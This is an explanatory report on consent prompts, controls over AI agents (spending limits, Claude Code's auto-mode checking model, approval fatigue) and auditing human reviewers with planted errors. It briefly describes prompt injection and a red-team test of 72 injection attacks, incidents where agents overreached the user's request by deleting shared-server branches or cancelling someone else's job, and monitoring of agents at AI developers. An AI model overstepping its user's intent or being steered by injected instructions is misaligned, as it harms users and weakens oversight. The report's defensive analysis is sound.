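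Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, argues that designers use permission prompts too often. Websites tend to show them as soon as someone arrives, before the person knows what the site is for. Many prompts also describe a technical capability, but people want to know what agreeing will let them do. Some risks are almost impossible to explain in one sentence. For example, a website that can read the list of fonts on a computer may be able to recognise that computer later.

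Chromium recommends letting the user start the process and then sharing as little as possible. To change a font, the user would pick one from a list the browser displays, and the website would receive only that font. Similarly, the benefits office's website could have an "Add a payslip" button and receive only the file the claimant selects, instead of asking for access to the claimant's files when the page opens. The claimant has to select a file anyway, so giving permission takes no extra effort.

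Prompts can still be useful. Chromium's research suggests that people often make sensible decisions about cameras, microphones, location and notifications, because they can judge the benefit and imagine the abuse. It also helps if they can see when an app is using the permission. Chromium's guidance is a design argument, not a controlled trial, and its suggestion of single-use permissions could make habituation worse because the app has to ask again next time. Balancing the need to ask against the risk of habituation is harder with AI agents, since they can take many more kinds of action than a phone app.

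### Defaults, layout and timing

Companies can use clear words and still steer people towards the choice that suits the company. The simplest way to do this is to set a default, the option that applies if a person does nothing. Older Android apps had all their permissions by default. Shen and colleagues surveyed Android users and found that 80 per cent knew they could withdraw these permissions. They also collected the settings of 4,636 other users, about 2,900 of whom had at least one older app. Only one had withdrawn a permission from such an app, although all of them had installed a tool for checking permissions.

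Many people who leave their settings unchanged may be content with them, but probably not all. When Shen and colleagues interviewed 20 people, 16 found the permission settings without help, but only two said they checked them regularly. Once they looked, five quickly noticed access they hadn't expected. "Why do Whatsapp have access to my location?" one asked. They could find and use the control but had had no reason to look at it. An occasional reminder might help, as long as it doesn't become another warning that people ignore.

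A designer can also make one choice easier than the other. Suppose the assistant's memory screen has a large green "Yes" button and a "No" in small grey text, and the question returns at every visit after someone chooses "No". Both words are clear, but a claimant in a hurry will eventually press "Yes". A fair design would make refusing as quick as agreeing, and would store a refusal for as long as it stores consent.

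The timing of a permission request and the explanation given with it also influence people's decisions. *Understanding User Consent Choices* (Elbitar, 2025) presents three studies of how the design of these requests affects what people choose on phones and websites. One of them, *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025), analysed 720 sentences and 428 screenshots from popular apps, then tested the effect of different phrasing on 960 people. Elbitar asks how to prevent developers from using these explanations to manipulate users.

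Users often don't realise who wrote the message they are reading. On iPhones, the app's developer writes the explanation inside Apple's permission box. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, 54.7 per cent of iPhone users thought it came from Apple's system or weren't sure. Chromium describes more blatant cases, in which websites tell visitors to click "allow" to prove that they aren't robots, when the browser's prompt is about something else.

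A company that wants people's data may have a reason to keep its requests vague. In a simulated request from a ride-sharing app, 56.2 per cent of iPhone users who understood the calendar permission granted it, compared with 66.4 per cent of those who misunderstood it. The difference was in the same direction in five of six comparisons, though statistically significant in only three. More cautious people might also read more carefully, so the survey doesn't prove that understanding led people to refuse.

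### The AI Act's instructions for use

The EU's AI Act requires clear instructions, but mainly for organisations. Its *Article 13* requires every high-risk system to come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight arrangements and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. If the company that sells the benefits model knows that it mishandles people with two employers, the city should be able to read about it in the instructions. A recital (an explanatory passage), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that providers should consider what deployers are likely to know already.

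Once Article 13 takes effect for benefits systems in December 2027, it will help the city, and also the clerk if the city passes on the instructions in a usable form. But it doesn't require the provider to write anything for the claimant, and it does little for someone using an AI system at home, who isn't a deployer under the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* cover separate duties that have applied since 2 August 2026, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Knowing this is useful, but it doesn't help anyone find or operate a control.

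### Can simple wording hide important details?

A short, friendly sentence can leave out facts that would make someone refuse, as Android's message about phone calls did. Lawyers and engineers therefore often want to include everything, and their drafts can become so long that nobody reads them. The usual solution is to put the main points first and let people open the details.

Layering doesn't always work. Android's permission list in 2012 had three layers: a large heading, a smaller label and a hidden box of details. For one permission, the heading was "Services that cost you money" and the label was "Directly call phone numbers". When Felt and colleagues asked what this permission allowed, 35 per cent of people chose making phone calls and 32 per cent chose charging purchases to a credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that many people relied on the heading.

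The first layer therefore has to be accurate on its own, because many people will read nothing else. It should also include anything that would change a typical reader's decision. A designer can check this by showing some people only the first layer and others the full text. If many more people refuse after reading the full text, the first layer is missing an important detail. The 12-month limit on the assistant's memory might be safe to leave for the second layer, but the fact that caseworkers can read that memory probably belongs in the first.

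Sometimes a setting covers too much for any wording to make it clear. Only about 10 per cent of Android users correctly identified everything covered by the phone permission, which combined at least five different powers, while 80 per cent did so for the location permission. Separating access to the phone's ID from making calls would be easier than explaining both in one line. Each extra setting adds another decision, though, so it is worth separating only powers that people might reasonably want to treat differently.

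Layered written notices are of little use to people who have trouble reading. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) studied users with limited literacy, along with apps for loans, gambling and trading, and reports that 85 per cent of participants did not understand basic app permissions. It also examines whether visual cues, translations and AI-written summaries could help. A spoken summary in the user's own language might be better than any written notice, but an AI system producing it could leave out an exception or invent one. The company would need to check each summary, in every language it offers, against what the setting does.

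## Can ordinary users control AI agents through permissions and plain instructions?

A phone permission covers a fixed kind of data or action, so a designer can describe it before the user agrees. An AI agent works out its steps as it goes, so someone who asks it to book a weekend in Lisbon can't know in advance which websites it will open or which personal details it will need to enter. The user can still control the agent at points before, during and after the task.

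### Seven controls on an agent

| Control | What it can prevent | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions set beforehand | The agent opens files or accounts that the task doesn't need | The task needs the access, and the agent misuses it |
| Preview of the plan | The agent books the wrong weekend because it misunderstood the request | The agent changes its plan after the user has approved it |
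| Approval prompt | One particular payment, message or deletion | The user has stopped reading the prompts |
| Limit on money or data | Any loss above the limit | Many small losses have added up below it |
| Stop button | Every step after the user presses it | The payment has already gone through |
| Activity log | The same mistake next time | The mistake in the log has already done its damage |
| Undo | Lasting harm from a reversible step | Someone has read the message or copied the data |

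Permissions and limits work even when the user isn't watching, but the other controls depend on the user's attention, sometimes at the right moment. If an agent takes a step every two seconds and the user needs ten seconds to spot a mistake and press stop, the agent will have taken five more steps. Stopping can also leave a task half done, such as a trip with a flight booked but no hotel, so the screen should then show what the agent has finished and what the user can still cancel. Designers can make undo more useful by delaying irreversible steps, for example by holding an email for a minute before sending it.

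Permissions are hard to set well for an agent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that granting permission at installation assumes the developer knows what data the software will need, but an agent's needs may only become clear halfway through a task. Asking the user each time suits an app that needs one or two pieces of data, but an agent may need many for one request. Broad permissions avoid repeated requests for approval but can allow too much access. For example, a faulty or dishonest travel tool might tell the agent to supply a passport number for a domestic flight.

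### From a sentence to an enforced limit

People would often rather tell an agent what they want than search through settings. "Do not spend more than £50 without asking me" sounds precise, but it has several reasonable readings:

| Purchase | The agent pays if the limit covers | The agent asks if the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes at £46, plus £6 delivery | The price of the item | The whole charge |
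| A £30 kettle, then a £28 lamp the same day | Each purchase | The day's total |
| A magazine at £5 a month for at least a year | The first payment | The full £60 commitment |

Software can turn the sentence into an enforced limit in five steps:

1. Interpretation. The software finds the points on which the readings differ. It can ask the user about them, or start with the strictest reading and let the user relax it.
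2. Conversion into a precise rule. Let S be what the agent has already spent today without asking, and c the full cost of the new purchase, including delivery and any minimum contract. The agent may pay by itself only if S + c ≤ £50. It can buy the kettle, but the lamp would bring the total to £58, so it has to ask. The rule also needs a separate clause for renewals, because a magazine that the user can cancel at any time costs only £5 today but may go on charging for years.
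3. Restatement. The screen might read: "I can spend up to £50 a day in total, including delivery. I'll ask before going over that, or before buying anything that renews." An example helps, such as the £46 shoes. A user who meant £50 per purchase can then correct the rule before the agent buys anything.
4. Enforcement outside the model. The agent never holds the card details. It sends each payment request to a separate program, which does the sum and asks the user for approval if the total is too high.
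5. Logging. The program records the original sentence, the rule that the user confirmed, and every request, including those it refused. The user can then see why the agent asked about a £28 lamp.

The program in step 4 has to set money aside as soon as it accepts a request. Otherwise two agents working at once could each find the full £50 available and spend £30 of it.

Even then, the program can fully enforce the daily cap but only partly enforce the rule about renewals, because it receives the amount and the shop but not the contract terms. It relies on the agent to read those terms correctly and report whether a £5 payment starts a twelve-month contract. A card number that works only once would block the later charges, though the user might still owe the money.

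Without these steps, the sentence is only text that the model considers. The model may follow it nearly every time, but it can misread it or lose track of it in a long task. A web page might also contain hidden instructions that redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection. An enforced limit still blocks the payment in all of these cases.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of agents that read too much into a request, adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some software). The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

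### What happened when people tried agents

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an AI agent use two commercial ones, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Each person spent up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, drawn from planning a holiday, making slides, and working out how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

Most of the 31 participants completed their tasks, and on average they rated the agents' usability good to excellent. But 14 ran into at least one operational error, and many didn't notice. Operator often froze without an error message, and people blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

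The controls that did exist confused people. Operator prompted one participant to press "Take Over" and sign in to Google Slides, and the participant thought it was handing back the whole job. Manus showed a detailed log, but it moved too fast to follow and used phrases such as "clicking element". Manus also accepted new instructions while it worked, but some people didn't send any because they feared it would lose its progress. One participant wanted a pause button and another a stop button. Some didn't want to give the agents their passwords.

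High ratings are weak evidence of control, since people who don't know that an agent has frozen can't decide to stop it. We can infer less about current agents from the errors themselves, because OpenAI has since merged Operator into another product, and Shome and colleagues chose tasks they already knew the agents could do.

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a study by Apple researchers, tested users' reactions to mistakes more directly. In 90-minute sessions, 20 people who had used agents before gave instructions to what they thought was an agent but was actually a researcher using the mouse and keyboard. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple study looks into how people expect to interact with AI agents*, the researcher sometimes deliberately got stuck or chose the wrong product, and participants could press a button to interrupt.

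Participants wanted to see what the agent was doing without approving every step. They wanted more control over purchases, account changes and messages to other people. They lost trust quickly when the agent guessed without telling them. These findings are useful evidence about where to put approval prompts, but they don't show that people would read them.

### Approval fatigue

The best data on approval prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, up from 93 per cent in the company's earlier account. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents.

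A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they noticed a danger. But plans come up less often and describe the work in terms of the user's goal, which probably makes them easier to judge than a line of code.

An experiment gives stronger evidence that people miss dangers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the habituation that researchers found with phone permissions.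 The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk.

Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 43 per cent of people who use Claude Code from the command line have set a rule that allows, for example, any Python program to run without a prompt. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

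People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic report, finds that new users interrupt Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users approve fewer steps individually. They instead monitor the agent as it works and step in if necessary. The interruption rate doesn't show whether they step in soon enough, and it may be higher for experienced users simply because they give the agent harder work.

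### A second model that answers the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* argues that constant permission prompts prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. In auto mode, a separate model checks risky actions instead of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it with a clever justification. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

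Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026, and on 22 October announced the same default for most Claude apps. The evidence it published covers only Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers.

The checking model reviewed the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers and blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review to the model's checks would have raised the total only to 943.

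Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and those who approved each step may have been doing riskier work.

The checking model does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. In an earlier test, the model missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action, the same difficulty as with the £50 limit. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

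Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. None succeeded in auto mode. But with only 72 different attacks, the failure rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent, by the rule of three. Without auto mode, Anthropic's latest models also resisted more than 99.9 per cent of the attacks, so the test shows little about what the checking model added.

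Some limits in auto mode are stricter. The checking model should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But this limit is less certain than a card that declines any payment over £50, because a model still has to recognise that the action is forbidden.

### Predicting what a user would allow

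The checking model in auto mode applies much the same rules to everyone. A personal assistant could instead learn what each user is willing to share. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data, participants could tell the assistant to always share it, tell it to never share it, or decide for this time only and be asked again. The researchers then used a program to predict the "always" and "never" answers from each person's other choices and those of similar people.

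The program was right 85.1 per cent of the time. A program that shared everything would have been right 69 per cent of the time, because that proportion of the answers were "always". With no record of a person's earlier choices, accuracy was 66.9 per cent. The program also wrongly shared data in 15.2 per cent of the cases where the person had answered "never".

The program's accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent on the requests where it was most confident, but these made up only 25.9 per cent of the total. The user would still have to answer the rest. The test also left out "ask me next time" answers, which were probably the hardest to predict.

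An agent that learns from users also learns their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed the agent needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. Even when they realised it wasn't needed, they shared it 38 per cent of the time.

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested plain instructions. They asked 307 people in Britain and the United States to write a short privacy statement about what they were willing to share. The same people then made 14,682 decisions about permission requests from 14 phone apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched people's decisions 66.5 per cent of the time without the statements and 70.4 per cent with them.

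The average gain was small, but results varied widely between people. Agreement rose by 55 percentage points for one person and fell by 33 for another. Help Net Security's *AI vs. you* reports that some people described cautious habits and then allowed wide access, while others did the reverse. A model that faithfully follows such a description will often make decisions that the person who wrote it wouldn't.

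Groschupp and colleagues suggest letting the model decide only when it is confident enough. At one setting, it handled 64 per cent of requests and never granted access that the person had refused. But the published error rates imply that nearly all of its decisions were refusals. In about 30 per cent of its decisions, it refused access that the person would have allowed. This may still be a sensible setting for sensitive data, where a wrong refusal is easier to correct than a wrong grant.

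### Explanations that change people's minds

Groschupp and colleagues also showed participants some of the model's decisions with its reasons. In 391 cases, the model had refused access that the participant had granted. After reading the explanation, participants accepted 61 per cent of these refusals. In another 220 cases, the model would have granted access that the participant had refused, and participants accepted 27 per cent of these decisions.

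Overall, the explanations made people more cautious. That was often an improvement, since participants had allowed 45 per cent of the requests that the researchers considered clearly unnecessary, such as Instagram asking for the camera when someone likes a post. But in 60 cases, an explanation led someone who had refused access to support granting it. Not all of these changes were unsafe, because many requests were a matter of taste, but Help Net Security notes that some people ended up backing unsafe decisions. The researchers can't tell how often the model persuaded people without being right.

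An agent's explanation of why it needs a bank statement could have the same effect. A prompt should therefore state facts the user can check, such as what data the agent will send and to whom, before giving any reason to agree.

### What the user gives up

The case for letting a model decide routine permissions is strong, because the alternative is often no review at all. People tire of permission prompts and approve nearly everything or switch them off, whereas a model isn't subject to fatigue. People without technical training can also rarely judge whether a line of code is dangerous.

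In return, users know much less about what the agent is doing and have less say over what counts as risky. The developer writes the default rules, sells the agent and gains when it can work for longer. Anthropic also produced or paid for most of the evidence in favour of auto mode. Careless users make different mistakes from one another, but a weakness in one checking model affects everyone who relies on it.

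The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, whatever its capabilities. They can choose separately for each kind of action. An agent could take easily reversed steps on its own, such as opening a web page or drafting a message. The user would decide whether to make large purchases, send messages to other people or permanently delete anything, much as the participants in Apple's study wanted.

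Fewer prompts won't be enough by themselves, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Ordinary users may do better with a question they can judge, such as "Pay £52 for these shoes, including delivery?", but the studies described here didn't test that. Until someone tests it, enforced limits on money and data are the safer protection, because they still apply when both the user and the checking model make a mistake.

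Users should also have a real choice about handing over these decisions. Claude Code users who had never chosen a permission mode received a notice, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. Many will probably never change that default. When someone first gives an agent access to a bank card or an email account, the software could ask how much the agent may spend and whom it may contact, and block all spending and contact until the user answers.

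## How can an auditor test human review and user controls?

Asking users how much an agent may spend protects them only if they understand the question, and a caseworker's review protects claimants only if the caseworker notices mistakes. An auditor can measure both users' understanding and caseworkers' ability to notice mistakes by treating the people and the screens as parts of the system. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends replacing nominal claims that a human is in the loop with explicit tests of reviewing power. The invented benefits office shows what such tests could involve.

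### What an override rate can mean

Suppose the office's caseworkers reject five of the month's 500 flags, an override rate of 1 per cent, and never reject a correct flag. This rate could mean that only five flags were wrong and the caseworkers caught them all, or that 50 were wrong and they caught only five. The auditor has already compared the flags with payslips and found that a tenth are wrong, so the caseworkers are missing nine errors in ten.

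A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. If 10 per cent of flags are wrong, caseworkers who reject 40 per cent of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the correct ones override 8.5 per cent of all flags. Caseworkers who rejected 8.5 per cent of flags at random, without opening a file, would have the same rate.

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger of domestic violence. Outside auditors found that officers accepted its recommendations 95 per cent of the time, according to the EDPS. Without the system's error rate, nobody can tell whether the officers trusted it too much. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests comparing the current override rate with one from the system's first months, when reviewers were more vigilant. This comparison works only if the model and the cases have stayed much the same.

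*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. To do this, the auditor can recheck a random sample of files that caseworkers have already decided. But a sample of 200 would contain only about 20 wrong flags if the model erred in 10 per cent of cases, and about two if it erred in 1 per cent. These are too few to measure precisely what share of errors caseworkers catch, so an auditor who wants a precise figure has to plant errors.

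### Planting errors in the queue

The audit team prepares 200 files in which the flag is wrong and something in the file, such as a payslip, shows why. Experienced caseworkers from another city confirm that each file has one right answer. The software then mixes the files into the ordinary queue. The office's caseworkers know that such tests take place, but not when or with which files.

Suppose the caseworkers catch 130 of the 200 errors, or 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 58 to 72 per cent. The interval assumes the results are independent, so it should be wider if some caseworkers are much better than others. The test can't reliably rank the caseworkers, because one who catches 13 of 20 errors could have a true rate between about 43 and 82 per cent.

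A caseworker who rejected every flag would catch all the planted errors. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists four possible outcomes of a screening decision: finding a threat, missing a threat, clearing a harmless bag, and wrongly stopping a harmless bag. To measure all four in the benefits office, the auditor also adds 300 files with correct flags. Suppose the caseworkers wrongly reject 15 of them.

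| | Test result | 95% interval | Expected in a month of 500 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags caught | 130 of 200 (65%) | 58–72% | 29–36 of 50 |
| Correct flags rejected | 15 of 300 (5%) | 3–8% | 14–36 of 450 |

On the central estimates, the office makes about ten more correct decisions a month with review than without it. At the unfavourable ends of both intervals, it makes seven fewer. Most of this uncertainty comes from the wrongful overrides, because correct flags outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. If the auditor can add more test files, most of the added files should have correct flags.

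This test begins only when a file reaches a caseworker. The auditor could also submit 100 invented claims with false information at the start of the process. If the model flags 60 of them, as its usual catch rate suggests, and caseworkers wrongly clear three of those, the office stops 57. Testing only the caseworkers would miss the 40 claims they never see. Brundage and colleagues warn that judging one component in isolation can mislead in this way.

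### Avoiding harm and unrealistic errors

An auditor shouldn't plant a false flag on a real person's claim, because the payment would stop. The test files need invented claimants, and the software must not send letters or money on their behalf. If a caseworker phones an invented employer, someone on the audit team has to answer. Adding all 500 files in one month would double the caseworkers' workload and delay real claims, while spreading them over ten months would add 10 per cent.

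The planted errors must also resemble the model's real ones. Suppose 150 of the 200 are obvious, and caseworkers catch 120 of them. The other 50 involve people with two employers, and caseworkers catch only ten. They still catch 130 in total, or 65 per cent. But in the real queue, 40 of the 50 wrong flags each month involve people with two employers. Weighted to match that mix, the catch rate is only 32 per cent, and review makes the office's decisions slightly less accurate. The auditor therefore has to study the model's real errors before inventing any, and report the catch rate for each kind of error.

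### What airports have learned

Airport security has used planted errors for years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's belongings, then tells the screener whether they found it. Screeners at one European airport found 88 per cent of these images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

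That figure probably overstates how many real threats they would find. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 images and judged about a third of the airport's projected images unrealistic. Some showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with a bag. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected images also do better on a certification test. Under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

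Undercover tests, in which people try to carry mock weapons through a checkpoint, are more realistic, but staff may notice them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, has examined these tests at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). GAO's *Aviation Security* describes how a contractor repeated local officials' tests at 40 airports in 2015. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests.

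The TSA then sent its own teams from headquarters to check local results. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* found that these teams still recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than local testers did. At one airport, GAO staff saw the local test coordinator standing at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said officers often recognised a test because officials always used the same bag.

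The detection rates in both GAO reports are secret, but Good Morning America reports that US screening failed 95 per cent of the time in earlier undercover tests. That figure isn't directly comparable with the European airport's 88 per cent success rate, since undercover testers try to defeat the whole checkpoint, not just the person reading the X-ray. Even so, a good score on projected images doesn't show that a checkpoint can stop a determined attacker.

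The TSA's inspection office now chooses airports at random, tests several checkpoints at once, and leaves after the first round, before word spreads. Its analysts report confidence intervals and decide in advance which results to exclude. An auditor of the benefits office could similarly test all ten caseworkers with the same kind of planted error in the same week, then stop using that kind of error.

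Testing programmes can also leave gaps, as the TSA's did. In 2013 nearly 14 per cent of US airports reported no projected-image results, partly because the software didn't work on some new X-ray machines. In 2017 only one of the 30 scenarios in the TSA's routine covert tests used the faster lane for low-risk passengers, although the agency's risk assessment listed 20 possible attacks through such lanes.

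Planted errors can also change how well people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. They missed fewer Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained one. In a second experiment, with two possible targets, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it.

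If caseworkers react in the same way, planting errors would help them catch errors, but mainly the kinds the auditor plants. A one-off test would also be misleading, because caseworkers would catch more errors during the test than before or after it. An office can avoid this by planting a few errors all year round, so that the test measures how caseworkers normally perform.

### Reviewers at AI companies

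*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for the staff who check what AI agents do inside frontier developers. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50. Apollo, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the paper reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

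Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code was a planted-error test, but it tested people hired to stand in for users. To test a developer's own reviewers, an auditor could plant a code change with a hidden backdoor, or give senior staff a flawed proposal to release a model and see whether they reject it. The auditor would have to ensure that the backdoor could never reach a real product. US law already requires this kind of test in clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

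### Testing whether people understand a control

To test the memory switch on the benefits assistant, the auditor recruits 60 actual claimants, including people who have trouble reading or use the site in a second language. Each has told the assistant about a divorce and now has to make it forget. The session has four steps:

1. The auditor asks what the switch will do to facts the assistant has already saved. This comes first, because people may learn the answer by trying the switch.
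2. The claimant tries to remove the divorce from the assistant's memory, without help.
3. The claimant says whether it worked and how sure they are, and the auditor compares the answer with what the system has stored.
4. The claimant tries to restore a fact deleted by mistake.

Suppose 54 people find the switch and 24 know that it leaves saved facts in place. The control is easy to find, but only about 40 per cent of claimants understand it (95 per cent interval 29 to 53 per cent). Whether the control passes depends on a criterion set in advance, such as nine claimants in ten. To compare two wordings, the auditor should show each to a different random group.

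Asking people how sure they are can reveal misplaced confidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused visible failures, but often missed silent ones and remained highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. Claimants aren't programmers, but a switch that leaves old facts in place also fails silently. An auditor should therefore test silent failures as well as obvious ones.

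### Timing the stop

For a stopping test, the auditor gives clerks a copy of the system that can't affect real payments, then loads the wrong year's income file without warning them. The auditor records when the first wrong flag appears, when a clerk notices it, when the clerk presses pause, and when every unfinished claim has reached the manual queue.

Auditors need to measure these times separately because the delay may not be at the stage people expect. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began, so a faster alarm would have made little difference.

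The auditor should also report how many clerks never stop the system. If 17 of 20 stop it within five minutes and the other three never do, the typical time looks excellent, but the system could keep freezing payments all day in three offices out of 20. Some sessions should simulate a busy but normal morning, since a clerk who pauses the system unnecessarily also delays claims.

### Records an auditor needs

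Tests show what people can do under particular conditions. To find out what happens the rest of the year, the auditor needs records.

| Record | What it helps to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case, and each caseworker's workload | Whether anyone had time to read the file | A file can be open while nobody is reading it |
| The model's output linked to the final decision | How often caseworkers override, and whether they are right | Caseworkers may correct the result later in another program |
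| Reasons for agreeing and disagreeing | Whether caseworkers used the evidence | Staff may paste in the same sentence every time |
| When someone found each error | Whether review caught it or a claimant did | Some errors never come to light |
| Number, speed and outcome of appeals | Errors that review missed | Many people with good grounds never appeal |

*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that working systems often don't record the link between the model's output and the final decision, and without it nobody can calculate an override rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording why reviewers agree with the model as well as why they disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies log whether they found each defect during review, after it, or once the work was in use.

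People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so if 12 of 20 appeals succeed, an auditor can't conclude that 60 per cent of all decisions were wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also recommends testing whether people can use the appeal process and checking that a different person re-examines the case.

Current audit laws require little of this testing. New York City's law doesn't cover the recruiters who use the scores. The conformity assessment in the EU's AI Act will cover human oversight, but it won't measure a particular city's caseworkers. Illinois's law comes closest to requiring such tests for frontier developers. A thorough auditor could use its clause on internal controls to ask about reviewers' time and workload, but the law doesn't list those records or require tests with planted errors.

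The external audits that the EDPS recommends would also examine when reviewers see the system's output, whether the interface helps them, and how the organisation trains them. The recommendation is guidance, not law, and the EDPS says that standard measures of oversight still need to be developed. In the meantime, the city could write its own requirements into the contract with the software company, starting with a log that links each flag to the caseworker's decision.
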